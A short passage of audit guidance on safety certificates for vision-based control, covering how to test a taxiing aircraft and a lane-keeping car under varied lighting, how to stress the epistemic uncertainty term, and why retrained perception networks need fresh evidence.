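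The auditor should not choose only the conditions that look hardest. From one starting point in the taxiing study, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because the network followed a brightly lit side marking. At night the marking was too dark to mislead the network, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. From another starting point, it failed only at night. The auditor should keep the monitor and the fallback active in these runs and count failures of the combined system.

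The next test is to recompute the safe set with the epistemic term multiplied by 0, 1, 2 and 3. For the lane car with a gain of 0.2, the certificate for 1,000 frames allows 0.43 m for noise and 0.3 m for bias. It fails once the bias reaches 0.47 m, so it would be invalid if the largest bias were about 60% above the estimate. If setting the term to zero hardly changes the safe set, the certificate allows for almost no epistemic uncertainty, and the auditor should ask what evidence supports such a small term.

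Finally, the auditor should count the independent drives that support each bound used in the reachable sets. A bound copied from a neighbouring region has a count of zero. Retraining the perception network on its known failures, which Chakraborty and colleagues also propose, resets every count to zero, because the new network may fail in places where the old one did not.
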